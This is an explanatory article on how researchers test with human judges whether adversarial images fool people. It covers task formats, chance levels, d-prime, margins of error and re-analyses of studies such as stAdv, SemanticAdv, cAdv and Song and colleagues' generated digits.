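# Human studies of whether adversarial images look genuine: designing the identification task and reading the results

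## What judges are asked, and what a perfect forgery would score

An adversarial image is built so that a classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, labels it wrongly while people still label it correctly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an early case in which a neural network labeled a picture of a vehicle as an ostrich after changes too slight for anyone to notice. A computer can quickly check that the classifier is wrong, but checking that people still label the image correctly requires human judges.

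Researchers can justify skipping the human check for some adversarial images, but not for images that come out of a generative model or that an attacker has edited freely. For those, they pay online workers to look at the images and answer a question about them, then report the answers as a percentage. The meaning of the percentage depends on the question and on how many images the judge saw at once, so the same figure can indicate a perfect forgery in one study and a fairly poor one in another.

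### Why early attacks could do without judges

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Most image files store each number in 8 bits, so they cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the range from dark to light. A classifier has no good reason to change its answer when no pixel changes by more than this smallest step, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that it may. A simple linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, all the shifts push the total the same way. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total moves by ε·m·n, which can be large because n is large. Deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack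 to work on them. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007, which is the size of the smallest 8-bit step on GoogLeNet's input scale, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

With a bound that small, researchers don't need to ask judges what the image shows or whether it looks genuine. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the reasoning in its definition of the bounded case. The attacker starts from an image that both people and the classifier label correctly, and changes it by at most ε. The new image therefore keeps the original's label, and it also keeps the original's appearance.

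The assumption that an altered image looks as genuine as its original is safe at a bound of 1/255 but becomes less safe as the bound grows, and bounds grew quickly. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the whole brightness range, on MNIST, the standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits. They defended so large a change by saying that people can still read the digits without difficulty. That is surely true, and it justifies keeping the original labels, but it doesn't show that the images look genuine, because a digit on a mottled grey background can be legible and still look visibly odd.

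Pixel distance is a doubtful measure of how people see images. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives two examples. A slight rotation of a photograph is almost invisible but counts as a large change, because nearly every pixel takes a new value. Erasing a few important edges can alter what people see, yet it counts as a small change. The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that none of the usual pixel distances fits human perception, whether they count the altered pixels, add up the changes or take the largest change. The paper also surveyed 32 others, 27 of which used such distances in their attacks. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed a good match with perception without offering evidence.

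Better measures may exist. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a distance, computed from a neural network's inner activations, that correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed an alteration across seven kinds of attack. The 2019 study had tested a distance of the same general type and advised against it, so it is unsettled whether such distances are better. The question matters less here than it may seem, because every distance has to be measured from an original image.

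### Images with no original to lean on

An unrestricted adversarial image need not be close, pixel by pixel, to any existing image. Song and colleagues define it as any realistic-looking image on which the classifier and human judgment disagree about the label, which makes the bounded kind a special case. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed tolerance for how altered the image may look to people. Some attackers freely edit an existing photograph, for instance by repainting a wall in another plausible colour. Others generate the image from scratch, usually with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones.

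An image generated by a GAN has no original image to take a label from. The attacker can request a 3, but the generator may draw something else. If the target network, the classifier under attack, classifies the image as a 5, either the network is wrong or the generator drew a 5. A computer cannot determine which, and Song and colleagues give this as their reason for using human judges. The image also may not look like a handwritten digit at all.

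### Three questions that get mixed up

Judges can settle three different matters, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

*Does the image keep its true label?* Song and colleagues showed workers a digit and a button for each possible label, plus one marked "N/A" for images that were not legitimate or belonged to no class. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which judges answer only this question. An attacker wins by submitting a picture that every judge calls unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle, and that the defender's model confidently assigns to the other class. The picture can look completely artificial.

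*Does the image look genuine?* *Generating Realistic Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs using Dual-Objective GAN Training* (Dunn, Melham and Kroening, 2019) calls a set of images realistic if a person cannot reliably tell whether a given one came from the paper's generator or from the real dataset. Genuine here means "like the real images in this collection", not "like a good photograph". Fazlija and colleagues stress this difference. Many pictures in ImageNet, the large photo collection they tested on, are old, low-resolution and unevenly lit, and a forgery that reproduces those faults should pass.

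Judges can be asked to tell an image from its original only where an original exists. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, workers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second, and said whether the two were the same or different. Some pairs were exact duplicates, included as a control, and workers called 4.1 per cent of those different. A flawless alteration would therefore score about 4 per cent on this test, and an attack that scored 5 per cent would be almost indistinguishable from the original.

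An image that passes the third test will nearly always pass the other two, provided that its original was genuine and correctly labelled. Passing either of the other tests does not reliably predict passing the remaining ones. A digit covered in speckles keeps its label but looks tampered with. An image in which a wall has been repainted looks genuine but differs plainly from the original photograph. A generator told to produce a 3 may produce a flawless 5, which looks genuine but has the wrong label, and a network that classifies it as a 5 is correct.

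The study by Papernot and colleagues has the first of these gaps. Their attack changed about 32 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, or 4 per cent, and its main version turned each of them to full brightness. They asked 349 online workers whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one. Workers named 95 per cent of the unaltered digits correctly, and 90 per cent of the altered ones when the attack had changed less than about 14 per cent of the pixels. The researchers concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but they hadn't asked workers whether anything looked wrong. They also noted that a variant of the attack that darkens pixels seems harder for the eye to detect, so the bright specks were presumably visible.

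Which of the three matters depends on what the attacker wants. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attacks this way in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter only needs to keep it watchable, because the audience wants the attack to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping. Someone who must get past a human guard needs an input that arouses no suspicion, but it doesn't have to match a particular original, because a guard who never saw the bare face can't compare the disguise with it. Being indistinguishable from a particular original is the strictest demand, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that many real attackers face it. For images generated from scratch, the relevant questions are what label people give the image and whether it looks genuine, which Dunn and colleagues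 tested in separate experiments.

### Four ways to ask whether an image is genuine

A trial is one judge answering one question once. The identification rate is the share of trials in which judges correctly pick out the generated or altered image. The evasion rate is one minus the identification rate, or the share of trials in which they fail to pick it out. Researchers may report either rate, so it is worth checking which one they used. The chance level is the rate expected if judges could see no difference, as would be the case with a perfect forgery.

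In the two-image task, a judge sees two handwritten sevens side by side, one from the dataset and one from the generator, and must say which is generated, with no "don't know" option. A judge who sees no difference can only guess and will be right half the time, so a perfect forgery escapes detection in 50 per cent of trials.

In the ten-image task, the judge sees nine sevens from the dataset and one from the generator, and again picks the one that looks generated. A judge who guesses will pick the forgery one time in ten, so a perfect forgery evades detection 90 per cent of the time, while one that judges always spot has an evasion rate of 0 per cent. Dunn and colleagues ran this version and measured an evasion rate of about 50 per cent.

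The judge may instead see a single portrait and answer "real" or "generated". A perfect forgery's score then depends on how often the judges call genuine portraits generated, and it is 50 per cent only if they lean neither way. Suppose that the judges are trusting and call only 30 of every 100 genuine portraits generated. If they cannot tell forgeries from genuine portraits, they will also call 30 of every 100 forgeries generated, so a perfect forgery evades detection 70 per cent of the time. With suspicious judges, who call 60 of every 100 genuine portraits generated, the same forgery evades detection only 40 per cent of the time. The evasion rate for a single-image task can therefore be interpreted only alongside the rate at which the same judges called genuine images generated.

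The last format is a rating. Fazlija and colleagues showed judges one photograph at a time and asked them to rate it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Ratings are not scored as right or wrong, so there is no chance level in the ordinary sense, and the benchmark is the average rating of genuine photographs. In their six experiments, that average was between about +0.6 and +1.0, well below the maximum of +2, because people who know that some of the pictures are fake become wary of all of them. An attack whose images averaged +0.8 could therefore be flawless.

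So an evasion rate of 50 per cent is a perfect score when judges choose between two images. When they choose among ten, it means they found the forgery in half of all trials, five times as often as they would by guessing. A forgery can also score above the chance level. If it evades detection in 60 per cent of two-image trials, and luck is not the explanation, judges can see a difference between the images but mistake the genuine one for the fake more often than not.

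### One scale for all the tasks

Psychologists met the same problem decades ago in experiments on faint lights and sounds. They solved it by converting each percentage into a measure of what the observer can perceive, called sensitivity and written d′ ("d-prime"). The model behind it assumes that each image gives the judge an impression of fakeness, which varies from image to image and from moment to moment. These impressions form two bell curves when plotted, one for genuine images and one for forgeries, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and nobody can tell the two kinds of image apart. At 1 they still overlap a good deal, and at 3 they barely do. The simple version of the model assumes that the two curves have the same width, but Georgeson concedes in *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of course notes on the method, that they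 may not.

With two images on the screen, the judge picks whichever gives the stronger impression of fakeness. On average the forgery leads by d′, but both impressions wobble, and the difference between two wobbling quantities has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one. The judge is right whenever the difference comes out on the correct side of zero. Working backwards from the share of right answers gives

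d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.75) is about 0.67. Judges who are right in 75 per cent of two-image trials thus have a d′ of about 0.95. The formula presumes that they do not favour the left or the right image as such.

There is no such short formula for larger line-ups. The judge is right only if the forgery makes a stronger impression than every genuine image, and the probability of that has to be computed with an integral. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) gives the values. In that table, 50 per cent correct corresponds to a d′ of 0.00 with two images and 1.47 with ten. A d′ of 1.47 corresponds to 85 per cent correct with two images, so if the model holds, a forgery that evades detection half the time among ten images should evade it only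 about 15 per cent of the time in a pair.

For single images, d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of forgeries that judges call generated and F is the share of genuine images that they call generated. Subtracting z(F) corrects for the judges' general trust or suspicion. Georgeson shows how much this can matter with an invented example. Doctors looking for tumours on X-rays catch 80 per cent of them and raise a false alarm on 20 per cent of the healthy X-rays. A machine catches 98 per cent and raises a false alarm on 38 per cent. Both are right 80 per cent of the time overall, but d′ is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine. The machine is better at distinguishing X-rays with tumours from healthy ones, but it is also more inclined to report a tumour.

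The table below shows the model's predicted evasion rates for forgeries at three levels of quality. The single-image row assumes that judges have no bias toward either answer.

| Task | Perfect forgery (d′ = 0) | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the generated image out of two | 50% | 24% | 8% |
| Pick the generated image out of ten | 90% | 66% | 33% |
| Call a single image real or generated | 50% | 31% | 16% |

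Only the task format changes within each column; the forgery and the judges' eyesight stay the same. The conversion relies on a simplified model of human behaviour, so it is more reliable for showing that two percentages are not comparable than for calculating either to two decimal places.

### How far a percentage can stray by luck

Even within one format a measured rate is only an estimate. Had the researchers run the same study again the next day, they would have got a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the one that an unlimited number of trials would give. For a rate p measured over n trials it is

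√(p(1 − p)/n).

An evasion rate of 50 per cent over 100 trials has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 40 to 60 per cent. Intervals calculated this way contain the long-run rate in about 95 studies out of 100. Because the interval narrows with the square root of the number of trials, halving it to ±5 points takes 400 trials, and ±1 point takes nearly 10,000. Rates near 0 or 100 per cent have narrower intervals. At 90 per cent, the chance level with ten images, 100 trials give about ±6 points. These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Twenty answers from the same judge are not independent, and they usually give less information than twenty answers from twenty people.

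When researchers compare rates, the p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size will detect a real difference of a given size.

Fazlija and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, so a non-significant result does not prove that judges cannot tell a forgery from the real thing. Suppose that a forgery evades detection in 42 of 100 two-image trials. The p-value against the chance level of 50 per cent is about 0.11, which is not significant. But if the forgery's long-run evasion rate were 42 per cent, a study of 100 trials would have only about one chance in three of a significant result. Raising that chance to four in five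 would take about 300 trials.

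## An altered photograph beside its original: AdvGAN, stAdv, SemanticAdv and cAdv

When an attack alters an existing photograph, researchers can show judges the altered version with the original and ask which looks more realistic. Four papers from 2018 and 2019 tested their proposed attacks in roughly this way, and judges chose the altered image in 39 to 49 per cent of trials. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would choose it about 50 per cent of the time. These rates are high, but judges saw each pair for only two or three seconds, and many answered dozens of times, which makes the percentages less precise than they appear.

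### A test borrowed from image colourisation

The procedure comes from research on colourisation programs, which take a black-and-white photograph and invent plausible colours for it. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) tested several programs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw a real colour photograph and a recoloured copy of it for one second each, then had unlimited time to click on the one with fake colours. Forty workers judged each program. Each practised on ten pairs with feedback, then judged 40 pairs without it. With the researchers' best program, workers chose the real photograph as the fake in 32.3 per cent of trials.

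In a tenth of the trials, the fake was an obvious one, with colours copied from another photograph. Workers caught it 87 per cent of the time. Such attention checks matter because careless answers can make a forgery seem more convincing than it is, since a worker who clicks at random is fooled half the time. If every attentive worker caught the obvious fakes, the 13 per cent of misses imply that about 26 per cent of the answers were random clicks. That would raise a true evasion rate of 30 per cent to about 35.

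Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) reused the test, without the attention checks, in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. They also retested the colourisation program, which scored 27.8 per cent instead of 32.3. Chance could explain the difference. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017) also caution in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors* that absolute scores may differ from one run of the test to another, so a difference of a few points between two papers means little.

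Researchers changed the test in two ways when they adopted it for adversarial images. They showed the two images together, usually for two seconds, so the judge could look back and forth. They also asked which image was more realistic instead of which was fake. A judge can notice that two photographs differ without knowing which is the original, particularly if the attack has bent a fence slightly or turned a red umbrella green. A score of 50 per cent therefore means that the altered image looks as realistic as its original, even if the alteration is visible.

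### How much a judge can see in two seconds

Chen and Koltun (2017) measured the effect of viewing time in *Photographic Image Synthesis with Cascaded Refinement Networks*. Their network generates a street scene from a map of where the road, cars and buildings go. They showed workers the generated scenes beside real photographs for randomly chosen times between an eighth of a second and eight seconds. Workers failed to identify the generated scene in 47.4 per cent of trials after an eighth of a second, 42.6 per cent after a quarter and 35.8 per cent after half a second. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) used the same range of times in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs* and also found that differences became easier to see with more time.

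People keep getting better at spotting generated pictures well past two seconds of viewing. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people saw single pictures for a randomly assigned time and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They recognised 72 per cent of the generated pictures after one second, 77 after five, 80 after ten and 82 after twenty. The share of generated pictures that more than half of viewers mistook for real fell from 43 per cent after one second to 17 per cent after twenty. Extra time helped most with objects that could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings, because these flaws are often away from the main subject.

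None of the four adversarial studies varied the viewing time, so the size of its effect on their images is unknown. A two-second score is fair evidence about someone scrolling past a picture, but the evasion rate is probably lower for someone who inspects it at leisure.

### Slight changes and smooth bending

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes AdvGAN, a GAN whose trained generator produces a slight alteration for any photograph almost instantly. During training, the GAN's second network pushes the generator towards changes that look natural, while the target classifier's outputs push it towards changes that cause the wrong label. Xiao, Li and colleagues altered 100 photographs, and Inception v3, an image classifier, put every one into the wrong class chosen for it at random. Fifty workers then made 500 choices, at most 20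 each, and picked the altered version as more realistic in 49.4 per cent of them.

That result is hardly surprising, because the attack changed no pixel by more than 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is two or three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Changes this small come close to making human judges unnecessary.

stAdv puts the judges to better use, because it moves pixels instead of changing their brightness, and pixel distance exaggerates such changes, as it does with a slight rotation. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the original, blended from the four nearest pixels there. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) choose the displacements that minimise

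L_adv + τ · L_flow.

The term L_adv shrinks as the target network moves toward predicting the wrong label. L_flow adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, and τ sets its weight. Neighbours that move together add nothing to L_flow, so the picture bends smoothly, like a print on a rubber sheet.

The researchers altered 600 photographs and collected 2,740 choices from 93 workers, each limited to 50. The workers chose the altered version in 47.01 per cent of trials, and Xiao, Zhu and colleagues concluded that their images were "almost indistinguishable from natural images". Chen and Koltun's generated street scenes had scored about the same when shown for an eighth of a second, but Chen and Koltun, who had also tested longer viewing times, called their results "clearly not indistinguishable" from real photographs.

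### Edited faces at two levels of difficulty

Face-verification networks decide whether two photographs show the same person by converting each face into a list of numbers and checking whether the two lists are close enough. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks such networks by editing one attribute of a face, such as changing the hair colour or adding glasses. It blends the original and edited faces inside an image generator until the target network mistakes the person for a different person chosen by the attacker.

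How much the attack must change the face depends on how close the two lists must be for the network to count them as a match. At the strictest setting, which allows fewer than one false match in 10,000 comparisons of different people, judges preferred the SemanticAdv face to the original in 39.14 per cent of trials. The figure for the comparison attack, CW, a standard method that searches for a small change to the pixels, was 30.27 per cent. The 77 workers made 2,620 choices, again after two seconds of viewing. At a looser setting, with one false match in 1,000, SemanticAdv scored 45.42 per cent.

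Qiu and colleagues describe 39.14 per cent as close to random guessing, which is generous, since judges picked the original three times in five. In sensitivity (d′), the three scores are about 0.39 for SemanticAdv at the strict setting, 0.16 for SemanticAdv at the loose setting and 0.73 for CW. Relaxing the setting raised SemanticAdv's score by 6.3 points, less than its 8.9-point lead over CW at the strict setting. The paper gives no score for CW at the loose setting, so it shows SemanticAdv's advantage only at the strict one, where both attacks leave visible traces.

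### New colours and new textures

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes two attacks. The first, cAdv, removes a photograph's colours and has a colourisation network recolour it in a way that misleads the target network. People would notice a blue road, but an umbrella can be almost any colour. The attack therefore sorts the photograph's colours into eight groups and gives the colourisation network samples of the true colour from the groups where its predictions are least uncertain. Fazlija and colleagues later tested cAdv with human judges again, using a rating scale. The second attack, tAdv, adds texture taken from a picture of the wrong class.

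Judges saw each pair for three seconds and had five minutes to answer. 598 workers took part, and at least ten judged each pair. The table gives the scores for these attacks and several others. BIM, the basic iterative method, builds up a pixel change in many small steps, and the researchers also ran it with a looser limit on pixel changes.

| Attack | Largest change to a pixel (average, on a scale of 0 to 1) | Evasion rate |
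|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.05 | 50.6% |
| BIM | 0.05 | 49.7% |
| BIM, limit relaxed | 0.21 | 35.5% |
| BIM, limit relaxed further | 0.35 | 33.2% |
| stAdv | not given | 47.0% |
| cAdv, true colours from 1 group | not given | 42.7% |
| cAdv, from 2 groups | 0.49 | 43.7% |
| cAdv, from 4 groups | 0.45 | 47.3% |
| cAdv, from 8 groups | 0.43 | 47.6% |
| tAdv, lightest setting | 0.20 | 43.3% |
| tAdv, heaviest setting | 0.32 | 40.6% |

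The paper's main table reverses the CW and BIM scores, but its results by object type agree with the order given here. The stAdv score matches the original stAdv study's to three decimals and is missing from the detailed tables, so it may have been taken from that study. Bhattad and colleagues describe 0.476 and 0.433 as the averages for cAdv and tAdv, but these are the scores of the best version of each. The average across all four versions is 0.453 for cAdv and 0.419 for tAdv.

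In the table, cAdv scores 10 to 14 points higher than relaxed BIM, even though it changes some pixels by more. Smooth recolouring evidently disturbs people much less than pixel noise of a similar size. Raising the number of groups from one to eight makes the colours more faithful, but it also reduces the share of attacks that still work after JPEG compression, a common defence, from 52 to 38 per cent.

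Judges probably did not always see an altered photograph beside its own original. The researchers describe 200 altered photographs per attack but 600 different pairs, which suggests that each altered photograph was also paired with the originals of other photographs. The scores by type of object also suggest this. Under BIM, judges chose altered pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, in 75 per cent of trials, and altered pictures of photocopiers in 27 per cent. If each picture had appeared beside its own barely different original, judges should have chosen it about half the time. They were probably comparing pictures of different objects and preferring some objects, such as ducks, to others, such as photocopiers. Such preferences obscure small flaws and pull an attack's overall score towards 50 per cent, which makes this test easier to pass than a comparison with the true original.

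### One margin of error for three sample sizes

The AdvGAN, stAdv and SemanticAdv papers all print their scores with a margin of ±1.96 per cent. But the half-width of a 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors, depends on the number of choices n. For AdvGAN's 500 choices it is

1.96 · √(0.494 × 0.506/500) = 0.044,

or ±4.4 points. For stAdv's 2,740 choices, it is ±1.9 points. A rate near 50 per cent has a margin of ±1.96 points when n is about 2,500. Qiu and colleagues do not say how their 2,620 choices were divided between the two attacks; an equal split would give margins of ±2.6 points for SemanticAdv and ±2.5 for CW.

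With the corrected margin, AdvGAN's interval runs from 45.0 to 53.8 per cent. This range includes both 50 per cent and stAdv's score of 47 per cent, so the two studies are not good evidence that AdvGAN's images look more realistic than stAdv's. The stAdv interval runs from 45.1 to 48.9 per cent, which excludes 50. If judges could see no difference, a result at least this far from 50 per cent would occur in only about two studies in a thousand.

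A result can therefore be near 50 per cent and still be statistically distinguishable from it. The stAdv result is near 50 per cent, since judges who pick the original 53 times in 100 have a d′ of only about 0.11. Whether a result is distinguishable from 50 per cent also depends on the size of the study, so a researcher who collects less data is more likely to find no significant difference. If stAdv had collected only 500 choices and obtained the same 47.01 per cent, the interval would have run from 42.6 to 51.4, and the paper could have reported no significant difference from guessing.

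### When one judge answers thirty times

These intervals treat every answer as independent, but the 93 workers in the stAdv study gave about 29.5 answers each. Some people have sharper eyes than others, or better screens, and their skill shows in all their answers. The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per judge and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same judge. If ρ is 0, repetition costs nothing. If ρ is 1, a judge's first answer settles all the others, and the study has only as many useful answers as judges. The design effect multiplies the variance, so the interval widens by its square root.

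The stAdv paper does not report ρ. A value of 0.05 would mean that the workers' individual evasion rates had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The design effect would then be 1 + 28.5 × 0.05 = 2.42, and the margin would grow from ±1.87 to ±2.91 points. The resulting interval, 44.10 to 49.92 per cent, just excludes 50. A ρ of 0.055 would be enough to include it. Uneven participation would be too, because the formula assumes that all judges answer equally often, and a few very active workers raise the design effect.

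| Attack | Choices | Judges | Score | Margin if answers are independent | Margin if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 500 | 50 | 49.4% | ±4.4 | ±5.3 |
| stAdv | 2,740 | 93 | 47.0% | ±1.9 | ±2.9 |
| SemanticAdv, strict setting | 1,310 (assumed) | 77 | 39.1% | ±2.6 | ±3.5 |
| CW, strict setting | 1,310 (assumed) | 77 | 30.3% | ±2.5 | ±3.3 |

SemanticAdv's lead over CW survives the correction easily: it is 8.9 points, with a margin of about ±4.9.

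The colourisation study gives a rough idea of realistic values of ρ. Forty workers with 40 pairs each give at most 1,600 answers per program, and if these were independent, the standard errors would be around 1 point. Zhang, Isola and Efros report standard errors of 2.2 to 2.8 points for the programs they compared. They calculated these by bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the study's own data and measuring how much the score varies. They do not say what they resampled, but resampling single answers would have given about 1 point, so they presumably resampled workers. In that case, ρ was between 0.06 and 0.19, and the value of 0.05 assumed for stAdv is just below that range.

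The correction changed one of their conclusions. Their program scored 32.3 per cent and its closest rival 27.2. If the answers were treated as independent, the p-value for that difference would be about 0.002, which would have counted as strong evidence. Their bootstrap gave 0.10, and they reported the difference as not significant.

The wider interval allows for an average rate of 50 per cent across all possible workers, but it cannot support the claim that stAdv's altered images are indistinguishable from the originals. If nobody could see a difference, every worker would be guessing on every trial. As long as the software placed the original at random on the left or right, the answers would be as independent as coin tosses, so ρ would be 0 and the narrow interval, which excludes 50, would be the right one. A positive ρ requires some workers to choose the altered image more often than others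 do, which they cannot do unless they see a difference.

### Photographs are a sample too

Readers of such a study want to know how the attack performs on photographs in general, but the judges saw only a sample of them. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) point out that the same problem arises for psychologists, who seldom allow for it. They show people a few pictures or words that stand for a whole category, then analyse the answers as if only the people had been sampled. According to Wolsiefer, the result then applies to new participants only if they see exactly the same pictures. A significant difference may vanish when someone repeats the study with different but comparable pictures.

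Photographs differ in how easily people judge them. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), the share of correct answers ranged from 26 per cent for the most deceptive picture to 87 per cent for the easiest. Zhang, Isola and Efros found some recoloured photographs that workers preferred to the original at least half the time, often because the original had odd colours, and others that never fooled anyone. An average doesn't show this variation. stAdv's 47 per cent could come from 600 photographs with equally faint flaws, or from 564 undetectable ones and 36 that every judge spotted. The difference would matter to an attacker who can choose which image to use.

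The cAdv study shows how the choice of pictures can affect a comparison between attacks. It gives separate scores for ten types of object. One version of tAdv scores 8 points below CW on average, but the gap is 16 points for golf carts, 14 for photocopiers and zero for umbrellas and nautilus shells. A study that used only umbrellas and nautilus shells would have found the two attacks equally realistic. The margin of error on the 8-point gap is about ±1.8 points if it reflects only the number of answers, which was at least 6,000 per attack. The margin grows to about ±3.8 points if the ten types of object are treated as a sample from all the types an attacker might use, though the gap is still clearly real.

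Judges and photographs can enter the same formula. If each photograph receives k answers, the design effect becomes approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ_judge + (k − 1)ρ_image,

where ρ_image is the correlation between two answers about the same photograph. The stAdv researchers spread their choices over 600 photographs, so k is only about 4.6, and a ρ_image of 0.05 adds just 0.18 to the design effect. Even so, together with the same ρ for judges, it moves the upper end of the interval from 49.92 to 50.02 per cent.

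With 20 photographs instead, k would have been 137 and the same ρ_image would have added 6.8, widening the margin to about ±5.7 points. Recruiting more workers to look at those 20 would have narrowed the margin only a little, because each new answer about a photograph mostly repeats information from earlier answers.

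## Digits generated from scratch: the two-image test of Song and colleagues

The altered photographs in the previous studies all had originals, so researchers could assume that each one kept its label and ask judges only how it looked. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), whose paper first circulated as *Generative Adversarial Examples*, generated handwritten digits from scratch, so they couldn't assume the labels were right. They first asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which digit each image showed, then tested whether the images could pass for real MNIST digits. In the realism test, judges picked out the generated digit in 76.8 per cent of trials when the attack targeted one network and 78.2 per cent when it targeted another. Dunn and colleagues later compared their own evasion rate with 21.8 per cent, which is 100 minus 78.2.

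### How the search can end with the wrong digit

The generator is a GAN that takes two inputs: the class of digit to draw and a list of random numbers, z, which determines everything else about the drawing. Song and colleagues trained it on all 70,000 MNIST digits. To attack a target network, they fix the class, say 3, start from a random list and adjust z step by step to minimise

L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

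L₀ falls as the target network becomes more confident in some label other than 3. L₁ penalises numbers in z that move too far from their starting values. L₂ falls as a second classifier, trained alongside the generator, becomes more confident that the image is a 3. The λs set the weights of the last two terms.

The attack keeps only images that the target network does not classify as a 3, including any that really aren't a 3. L₂ is meant to prevent such mistakes, but *AT-GAN* (2019), which presents a rival attack, points out that an image can satisfy the second classifier without looking realistic to a person. On MNIST the second classifier gave no protection, because Song and colleagues list a weight of zero for L₂ in those attacks. Only the requested class and the pull towards the starting point kept the image a picture of the intended digit.

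They offer a theoretical reason to expect the target network to err more often than the generator. The generator turns a short list of numbers into a much longer list of pixels, and the classifier turns those pixels into ten scores. For random linear functions, they prove an upper limit on how far a small change in the input can move the average output, and the limit is lower when there are few inputs and many outputs. A small change to z should therefore alter the drawing less than a small change to the pixels alters the classifier's scores. They acknowledge that they have not proved this for real networks, which are not linear, so they relied on the workers to measure how often the generator goes wrong.

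### Five votes on each digit

Each page showed a worker ten images, with the label buttons and an "N/A" option for anything that wasn't a proper digit. Five workers labelled each image, and Song and colleagues took the majority vote as its true label. When they tried the procedure on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6 per cent of the majority votes were correct. This is good evidence that workers read clear digits accurately, but it doesn't show whether they press "N/A" when they should, because every MNIST image is a digit.

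All five workers agreed on only about 40 to 55 per cent of the adversarial images, depending on the dataset (Song and colleagues also attacked classifiers of house numbers and faces).

The main targets were two networks with certified defences, one built by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. Each comes with a mathematical proof that, for particular images, no change of up to ε per pixel can alter its answer. At an ε of 0.1, the proofs guarantee that a pixel attack can succeed on at most 35.0 per cent of images against the Raghunathan network and at most 5.8 per cent against the Kolter–Wong network.

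Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit for each network, all of them misclassified by that network. An image counted as a success if workers voted for the digit the generator had been asked to draw. The success rate was 86.6 per cent against the Raghunathan network and 88.8 per cent against the Kolter–Wong network. Both networks' proofs still hold, but they only ever covered small pixel changes. For that reason, a reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called the results somewhat misleading as a test of the defences.

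Success rates were much lower for the digit 1 than for the rest, at 48.3 and 57.3 per cent. Without it, the averages would have been 90.8 and 92.3 per cent. The next lowest rate, for the digit 7, was about 81 per cent against both networks. Song and colleagues do not explain the difference. A 1 is usually a single stroke, so there may be few ways to draw one that a good network fails to recognise, and a search for such an image may well produce something that isn't a 1.

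A high score on the labelling task is weak evidence that the digits look genuine. In another experiment, Song and colleagues attacked a network trained on adversarial images to make it more robust. They ran the attack once as usual and once with added noise of up to 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range. The success rate was 85.2 per cent without the noise and 85.0 per cent with it, because the workers were asked to read the digits and could still do so with that much noise.

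### Equal success first, then realism

If noise doesn't matter, an attacker could skip the generator and add noise to real digits. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the small signed step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times while keeping the total change to each pixel within ε. The proofs cover only changes up to a certain size, so PGD with a larger ε can fool certified networks too. Song and colleagues argued that the resulting digits look obviously altered, and they ran the realism test to show it.

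A larger ε makes PGD succeed more often but makes its images look worse. At an ε of 0.1, the digits would be fairly clean, but no more than 5.8 per cent of them could fool the Kolter–Wong network. At a much larger ε, nearly all of them might fool it, but they would be heavily noisy. Because the choice of ε affects how realistic PGD's images look, a comparison of realism is informative only if both attacks fool the network about equally often.

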